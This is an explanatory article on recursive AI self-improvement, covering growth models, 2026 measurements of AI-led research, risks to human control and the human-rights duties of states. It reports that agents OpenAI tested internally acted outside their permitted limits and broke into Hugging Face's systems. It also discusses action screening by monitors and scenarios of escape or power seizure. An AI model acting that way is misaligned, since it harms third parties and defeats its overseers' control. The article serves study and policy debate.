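# Protecting human rights and human control against a rapidly self-improving AI

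## What would people need protection from if AI could improve itself?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same, with humans doing less of the work each round. No company has reached the full form, in which a model develops its successor without human help. But frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already hand a large part of their research to those models and aim to hand over more. If the process became fast enough, AI could change faster than legislatures pass laws or courts hear cases. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers have proposed many ways to protect people if that happens, including stricter readings of human rights law, inspectors inside AI companies, and agreements between states to slow AI development.

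### From Good's argument to the feedback loop

The idea that AI could improve itself is much older than the AI industry. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published an essay about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

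Work on that condition has since become a research field called alignment, which tries to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. According to Fortune (2026), some people hope that self-improving AI systems would discover better alignment methods themselves, but many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep pace with the systems' other abilities.

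Good's argument required a machine that beats humans at everything. The modern argument, as made in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), requires only that AI systems become good at one job, AI research and development. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

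In the self-improvement loop, AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. This workforce can grow very large because a company can run as many copies of a model at once as its compute (the hardware and processing time used to train and run AI) allows. Frontier developers employ thousands of human researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level in AI research, a single developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if those models cost about as much to run as today's. Because software doesn't have to be manufactured, a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

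Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up its own development more than earlier technologies did, because it could do more of the work. Better chips also run better chip-design software, but that software leaves most of the thinking to engineers, whose number and speed change slowly. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the research. Scarce compute, harder problems and long training runs could still slow this process, but by how much is an open empirical question.

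### How much of the work AI does now

Almost all the figures come from the companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Writing code is only part of research, so the share of research that AI leads is more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, introduced that measure and two others, on the oversight of AI agents (models set up to act on their own through many steps) and the division of compute. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. This means that Claude completed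 that share of the work with only high-level human supervision. AI took some part in more than 90% of the research, but Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any of it. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a different measure, agent running time, and reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. An hour of an agent's running time need not equal an hour of a researcher's thought. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Still, OpenAI judges that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

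At both companies, the work people keep for themselves is mostly judgement. At Anthropic, they decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, pick the ideas worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic has run two tests that bear on how long that will last. In one, its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But staff had picked these moments because the human had done badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was already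 strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore evidence that models are improving, but it is little evidence of whether they match human researchers overall.

In the other test, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor performs alone and how well the strong model performs when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week or so. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment.

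Sceptics see all this as ordinary progress that has been well publicised. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argues that more AI-written code makes the technology helpful but falls short of "a great leap". The article also notes that Anthropic issued its warning days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The sceptics have a point about code, and Anthropic partly concedes it. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The complaint about motives is harder to weigh. It is a good reason to want figures from other sources, though it doesn't show that any of Anthropic's are wrong.

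METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Most of the evidence is not public, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Georgetown research centre held in July 2025, records disagreement among experts about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but concludes that the possibility warrants preparation anyway. That seems right, because a person can think an intelligence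 explosion improbable and still want protections ready for it.

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, and some models are never released. This practice is called internal deployment. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing, because the systems that automate AI research are used inside the company first.

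### Three dangers

An intelligence explosion could also bring medical cures years or decades sooner, and Chan and colleagues count such benefits alongside the risks. There are three main kinds of danger to people's rights and to human control, and they require different defences.

People could lose control of an AI system, meaning that they could no longer correct, restrain or shut it down. Self-improvement makes this more likely in two ways. First, people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to recognise them. Second, a misaligned system that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. The occasional misbehaviour of today's models might then become more common and less understood with each generation until, in the scenario Anthropic sketches, people lose control altogether. Chan and colleagues include human extinction among the possible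 outcomes. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing internally had acted outside their permitted limits and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Developers have defences against such behaviour. Anthropic screens every action its research agents take before they carry it out. KSL reported that in August 2026 Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, which is more than 20,000 in a month. These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm, or how many harmful ones got through.

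A few people could also use the AI to take power. Solving alignment, in the narrow sense of making the AI obey its developer, would not prevent this, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a commander who wanted to seize power. Chan and colleagues argue that courts, parliaments, rival firms and rival states restrain one another only while none of them is vastly better than the rest at thinking and at carrying out plans. Internal deployment adds to the concern because the first people with access to the strongest systems would be a small group inside a company, or whoever commands that group.

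The last danger is that people could lose their bargaining power because nobody needs their work. This could happen without an escape or a plot. Governments and employers now have to take some account of people because they can strike or withhold taxes. If AI did nearly all useful work more cheaply, people might keep all their current legal rights but lose much of the pressure that made others respect those rights. There is less evidence for this danger than for the other two. Anthropic says only that it is hard to predict an economy in which human labour is no longer competitive, and it expects that self-improvement alone would not immediately change how industry, markets and societies work. This danger may well be the slowest of the three to arrive. It would also be the hardest to date, since no single event would mark it and every step could be lawful.

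Protecting people against one of these dangers can make another worse. Keeping the most capable models inside one well-guarded laboratory may lower the risk of an escape, but it also gives very few people control over them.

### Rights and institutional safeguards

To be protected, people need institutional safeguards as well as rights. A right is a claim that a person holds against a duty-bearer, which is the state, company or person obliged to respect it. An institutional safeguard is a rule or body that makes the right hold in practice by detecting and stopping breaches. For example, the right to liberty forbids the police to lock somebody up without legal grounds. If they do so anyway, the prisoner's release depends on a judge who can order the jailer to bring the prisoner to court and justify the detention, and on the jailer obeying the judge.

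Rapid self-improvement would weaken rights and safeguards in different ways. A right keeps its meaning as machines become more capable. A ban on arbitrary detention, for example, means the same thing whether a sergeant or an AI system makes the arrest. But a right needs a duty-bearer who can be held to it. Courts could not hold an AI system to account once it had escaped its developer, and suing the developer would not bring the system back. Safeguards can act directly on the danger, by switching off a machine or refusing a licence, but each one depends on people who can see what is happening and have the power to intervene, and an intelligence explosion could take away both abilities.

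People need rights as well as safeguards. A body with the power to shut down AI systems still needs a rule about whom it serves and what it may not do, because without one it protects whoever runs it.

### Four tests for a protection

Proposed protections fail for quite different reasons, and four questions bring most of those reasons out:

1. Is it in place in time?
2. Does it survive a large capability gap, that is, a large difference in ability between an AI system (or whoever commands it) and those meant to check it?
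3. Does it prevent a loss that nobody can undo?
4. Can somebody abuse it?

Timing matters more here than in most fields of law, where legislators can wait for a harm and then respond. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and Anthropic points out that states took decades to build the trust and the systems they use to check one another's weapons. An existing court or regulator therefore starts with an advantage over a better body that has only been proposed.

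The capability gap between AI and humans is the test that familiar institutions are most likely to fail, because they were designed for humans to check other humans. Anthropic already has a mild version of this problem, as human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. Protections that require someone to understand or outwit the AI will weaken as the gap widens. Control over something physical, such as a data centre's electricity supply, might last longer, though it would do little against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. AI systems may far surpass humans in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before they do so in general, and rivals could stay roughly level if many of them have similar systems. But a protection is weak if it works only in these more favourable cases.

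The question about irreversible loss arises because courts mostly repair harm after it has happened. They award compensation, quash decisions and release prisoners. That is good enough for someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in in roughly the same way, by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and tightening its controls. It could do that because it still controlled its own systems. After a lasting loss of control, or a seizure of power that no army or electorate could reverse, nobody would be able to order a repair.

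Strong protections carry a risk of abuse. Chan and colleagues caution that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. An agreement to pause can also be abused if a participant uses it as cover to get ahead in secret. The tests conflict here. Letting an official shut down any data centre within the hour scores well on time and on irreversible loss, but it creates a power that a would-be autocrat would want to capture. Dividing that power among several bodies makes it harder to abuse but also slower to use.

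## How fast could it go, and why would slow institutions fail?

AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. When AI systems help build better AI systems, progress speeds up only if their help grows faster than the difficulty, so this help does not by itself cause an intelligence explosion. Economists study the relationship between the two with an equation they first wrote to describe economic growth.

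### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much research an AI system can do on a fixed amount of compute. Better systems do more research, so the speed at which A rises depends on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A rises over time, k is a constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly current quality affects further progress. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. If p is below 1, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last (about 1.4 times as long when p is 0.5). If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line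 at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows where the exponent comes from. The starting point is a standard model of how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The number β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed staff of human researchers and β above zero, A grows more slowly than an exponential.

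Full automation changes what L is. If AI systems do all the research, the labour available is the compute they run on, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, A. Writing CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the company's compute stays fixed, δC^λ is constant and can replace k. The equation then returns to its simple form, with p = 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when the gain from a growing AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

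Chan and colleagues use a different number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. This ratio also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so both models put the boundary between speeding up and fading out in the same place. Away from the boundary the two numbers differ. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, for example, p is 1.2 and r is 1.4. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent p.)

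### How large are the returns?

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared the growth in research effort with the growth in software efficiency for each of three fields, computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers.

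Chan and colleagues use these figures to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes p 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as now, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the calculation is continued, software quality becomes infinite less than two months later. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding at some point, quite possibly before progress reaches ten times today's pace.

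The data are also weak. Of the three 90% credible intervals for r, only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies wholly above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Paper counts miss ideas that cross from one field to another, such as residual connections, a design feature that language models took from computer vision. The averaged λ is 1.40, although Ord's model caps λ at 1. A value above 1 would mean that researchers become more productive as more of them join, so the figure probably reflects the paper counts more than how research works.

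Chan and colleagues add that companies' compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more hardware. That would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and counting those would make r higher.

### Compute, stubborn tasks and waiting time

Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues examine. The estimates of r leave out the other three: limited compute and data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and processes that take a long time no matter how clever the researcher is.

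Researchers need compute to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input at a leading company. If the AI workforce grows while compute does not, the effective returns fall to a third under a common economic formula, which puts all their estimates below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether researchers can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models and got opposite results: in one, researchers can substitute for compute, while in the other the two are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

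The disagreement is over whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that software progress alone cannot produce an explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones, and AI systems might get better at it.

Another piece on the same question, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a formula in which compute and labour are complements. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This rules out a singularity, but a legislature would still have little time to respond, because a year's progress would take 12 days.

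Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. A data shortage would affect AI research less than most fields, because an agent can change a program, run it and see at once whether it works. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. AI might therefore become much better at improving AI well before it becomes much better at medicine.

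Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, identifies another flaw in the standard model. In that model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Efficiency gains alone are limited by the tasks that only humans can do, while capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks.

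An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52), and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. In this model, AI can cause an explosion by automating research fast enough, even if it never automates all of it. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the real odds may be lower. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

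The last friction is time. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain fed back at once, but real systems improve in steps. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the loop once, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If this can never fall below a week, at most about 52 rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the steps. For A to reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop would have to run infinitely many times before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for all the rounds to take a finite time in total. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would meet this condition because they add up to four years, but rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would shrink too slowly, since their sum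 has no limit.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Training runs can now take three months or more. Developers can shorten this time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far this can go. Ord considers it quite plausible that AI progress will speed up as the time between generations shrinks, settle into fast but steady exponential growth once that time can get no shorter, and finally level off.

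The process could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human-only pace. It makes little difference to courts and parliaments whether the growth curve also reaches infinity at a finite date.

### The sceptics' case and the 2026 evidence

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody has seen the intelligence explosion Good described sixty years ago. Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human researchers made every major breakthrough in AI design from 2023 to 2025. Performance rose smoothly with compute, with no sudden acceleration. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points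 in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The test scores are poor evidence because MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains have to shrink as models get near the top. The claim about who does the research also looks outdated. The agents in Anthropic's 2026 supervision study designed their own experiments, and Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that thought up research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. Progress also seems to have sped up. Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI systems can complete used to double about every seven months, and has doubled about every three since 2024. Tadepalli uses a more cautious range of four to seven months.

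El Louadi's central observation still holds, however, because nobody has yet measured a self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would require each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the productivity gains that engineers report puts the figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived. It has been rising lately, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, adds that gains over a few generations need not lead to sustained acceleration.

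Regulators who wait for clearer numbers may not get a clear answer from them. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions, since later returns may differ from earlier ones. When r is close to 1, small measurement errors also determine the answer. The evidence therefore suggests that an explosion is about as likely as not if companies automate most AI research, and that governments may not know until late whether they face one.

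El Louadi also objects on political grounds that talk of superintelligence distracts from the power a few companies already hold. That power is real, but an intelligence explosion would add to it, so anyone worried about concentrated power has reason to worry about an intelligence explosion too.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision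 within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

People would still think, talk and learn at their old speed while technology sped up, so history might come out differently instead of just running faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a world where technology advances at its usual rate but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also run on fixed timetables. They mention that the US drug regulator has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and that a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

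They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow down, and their argument does not depend on a self-sustaining software loop. It starts when AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by then and software improves without accelerating, but total research effort still rises about ten-million-fold over the next ten years. By their estimate, a century of progress would take a 10,000-fold rise, even allowing for slow physical experiments. These are very rough numbers from March 2025, and the allowance for experiments is little more than a guess. But the projected rise is a thousand times the required one, so the conclusion could hold even if the estimates are far off. If it does, a low value of r would not be enough to keep institutions safe.

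Something similar is already visible on a small scale. In December 2025, New York enacted its RAISE Act, which puts safety and reporting duties on large frontier developers. A legislator looking at Anthropic then would have seen people leading nearly all of its research. The trade news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so companies and officials had about a year to prepare. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, four months before the law was due to take effect.

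Legislatures can be quicker. California enacted a comparable law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it was in force by January 2026. But neither state's timeline includes the months of drafting and debate before enactment, and neither state was dealing with an intelligence explosion. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, New York's one-year wait would span ten years of progress at today's pace.

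### What cannot wait for better AI

One argument against preparing now for much more capable AI is that if the AI is misaligned and takes over, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can work out better laws than people could write today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs, for instance, makes less sense if AI will soon do it far better. Some problems can also be put on hold until AI can help. States could agree that nobody sends probes to settle other star systems for now, and work out fair rules later with AI advice.

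The reasoning fails when a threat arrives before the AI that could help with it. A group could seize power using moderately capable AI, well before anyone has a superintelligent adviser to consult, and would then control the adviser when it was built.

Slow institutions also fail when the chance to act disappears before they use it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and better advice does not necessarily speed up the bargaining. Politicians and company heads usually serve for years, so whoever holds office at the start of an intelligence explosion may hold it throughout. People will also agree to some things only while they do not know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources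 to a 20% chance of having all of it. After the race, the winner has no reason to sign. Similarly, within a country, almost everyone can now support a rule against one person or a small group taking complete control of government, but those who stand to gain from AI will resist it once they know who they are.

This last argument is persuasive about timing, but it depends on the promise being kept. A winner with no reason to sign an agreement after winning also has little reason to honor one it signed earlier, unless something can still deter or prevent a breach. An early agreement is therefore worth much more if it creates an institution or technical limit that does not depend on the winner's goodwill.

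Early work can also determine who gets AI help and what kind. Purchasing rules or data privacy concerns may prevent officials from using advanced systems at a crucial moment, and resolving these problems takes time. Developers are already shaping their models' character, including whether a model will help a politician pursue narrow self-interest, and later AI advisers may inherit those choices.

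This suggests a rough order for protecting people's rights. Detailed technical rules, such as which tests a model must pass, will go out of date quickly, and officials can revise them with AI help. Three questions need answers first, because the answers determine who will be able to revise those rules: who may order a company to stop, whom its AI systems must obey, and what no government may do to its citizens.

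### Could governments speed up too?

There is a good case that this picture understates what government could do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could speed up safety research and efforts to steer and adapt to risks. An agency could use it to read incident reports, draft rules and check a company's figures within hours. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI.

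Much of ordinary life would stay slow even if AI improved rapidly. Factories take years to build, drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and elections happen on fixed dates. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems far beyond human ability might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

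This is a strong reply to the fear that people will suddenly lose their bargaining power, since that depends on AI spreading through the whole economy. It is a weaker reply to the other two dangers, because an AI system could escape control, or a small group could use one to seize power, from inside a single company, even if factories elsewhere were slow to change. AI also does not help attackers and defenders equally. It could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

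Some of the slowness in government also protects people. A notice period gives them time to object to a decision, a trial gives the accused time to prepare a defence, and a campaign gives voters time to hear more than one side. AI can shorten the paperwork around all of these, but people cannot read, argue and make up their minds ten times as fast. A government that kept up by skipping those steps would take away some of the rights it meant to protect. It would do better to hold hearings and votes now on powers it may need later, before AI can make a decade of progress during a year of debate.

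## What do human rights already require of states and AI companies?

Human rights treaties already set many of the limits on what governments may do to their citizens. Most states accepted these treaties decades ago, so the protections are in place before any new law is passed. In 2019 Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, called on human rights scholars to take superintelligence seriously, along with the discrimination and surveillance that AI already made possible. Lawyers have since tried to determine how far the existing duties cover a danger that the treaties' drafters did not foresee.

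### The rights most at risk

Most of the rights at stake are in two 1966 treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the "civil covenant" below) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the "economic covenant").

| Right | Where it stands | What could threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Civil covenant, Article 6 | An AI system that escapes control, or a ruler who kills with one |
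| Self-determination | Both covenants, Article 1 | A people loses the power to decide its own political future |
| Political participation | Civil covenant, Article 25 | Rulers no longer need voters' work, taxes or consent |
| Privacy | Civil covenant, Article 17 | Cheap analysis of everybody's messages and movements |
| Freedom of thought | Civil covenant, Article 18 | Persuasion by systems far more capable than their audience |
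| Subsistence | Economic covenant, Article 11 | Most people can no longer earn a living |
| Effective remedy | Civil covenant, Article 2(3) | Nobody can identify or stop whoever caused the harm |

In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, Article 4 of the civil covenant lets a government suspend some rights, including privacy and political participation, but never the right to life or freedom of thought. An intelligence explosion could well count as such an emergency. A government might then lawfully postpone an election or read private messages, provided it declared the emergency and did no more than the situation strictly required.

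The American philosopher Henry Shue proposed a different order in *Basic Rights* (1980). He called a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it, and he counted physical security, subsistence and some liberties as basic. Somebody who is starving, or who expects a beating for speaking up, can make little use of a right to vote.

Shue's basic liberties include participation in the institutions that govern one's life. To explain why, Shue considered a kindly dictator who feeds and protects everyone. On Shue's account, the subjects have no right to food or safety, because a right is a social guarantee against common threats and they could do nothing if the dictator stopped providing them. People who lived on the generosity of an AI company or an AI system after their work had lost its value would be in the same position.

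By this test, the rights to life, subsistence and political participation come first, and self-determination belongs with participation. Guaranteeing any of these rights requires, among other things, an effective remedy for violations. Freedom of thought arguably qualifies too, because people would not resist losing their other rights if a machine could talk them into anything. It is less clear whether privacy qualifies.

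The philosopher James Nickel argued in 2008 that one right can support another without being indispensable to it. For example, a hungry prisoner still benefits from the ban on torture. Shue's test avoids this objection only if enjoying a right means enjoying it with full security, but then education, fair trials and much else also count as basic. So the test is better at showing that a right matters than at showing that others can wait. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between basic rights, such as when a government says it must suspend elections to keep people alive.

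### Does the right to life oblige states to regulate AI?

Three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
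2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. Where harm could be serious and irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay.
3. AI might cause human extinction, although experts disagree about how likely this is.
4. States must therefore regulate it now.

States have a well-established duty to protect life. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, expects them to guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and it can find a breach even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar duties in cases involving a waste site, a reservoir and a natural disaster. Since the threat need not come from a person, the duty would cover threats from an escaped AI system.

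The law is less clear about how close the threat has to be. In complaints that the police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court asks whether there was a "real and immediate risk". It also rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that the law has since changed, citing *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to life that rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years.

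But the Torres Strait Islanders who brought that case lost on the right to life. The Committee's majority reasoned that 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect them, and it found breaches only of their rights to private and family life and to their culture. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI. That argument would be weak if a decade of AI progress could happen in a year, but the Committee would have to accept that forecast.

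The claim about precaution is more contested. The principle is best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, and many environmental treaties contain a version of it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards making it customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Some scholars hold that it applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in its 2019 guidance on the right to life, but it too was addressing environmental harm.

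Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or only permits them to. Even permission would be useful if a state's restrictions on AI products were challenged under trade law. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more basic objection, that strong precaution can forbid every option because each has its risks. Slowing AI might delay a cure, for example. But Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and Druzin and colleagues rely on that exception.

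Their conclusion may not need a general principle of precaution. The duty to guard against foreseeable threats is better established, and threats from AI have become easier to foresee. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a government could hardly call a loss of control unforeseeable. It could still dispute that extinction would follow, but the right to life also covers much smaller disasters.

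For dangerous activities in general, the European Court expects states to have rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, but it leaves them a wide choice of means. Druzin and colleagues do not propose specific rules for AI. A court could therefore more easily rule against a state that had done nothing than against one whose rules were too weak.

One proposal would make developers prove that a product is safe before selling it, because developers hold most of the information about the danger. Current law offers little support for this. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. A check at the point of sale would also miss models that a company uses only internally.

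### People abroad, proof and enforcement

A catastrophe that began in a Californian data centre could kill people in Kenya. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for serious harm abroad caused by activities on their own territory. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In 2024 it rejected a climate change complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because those countries' emissions did not place people in Portugal under their jurisdiction.

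Causation is also hard to prove. On the same day, the European Court ruled for an association of older Swiss women without requiring proof that better climate policy would have prevented the harm. The association only had to show that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing it. That standard would help somebody complaining about weak AI rules. But the Court refused to treat the individual women as victims because they had not shown that climate change affected them personally and severely enough. Everybody is exposed to extinction, so an individual would struggle to show that they were especially affected, and they would have to complain before the harm occurred.

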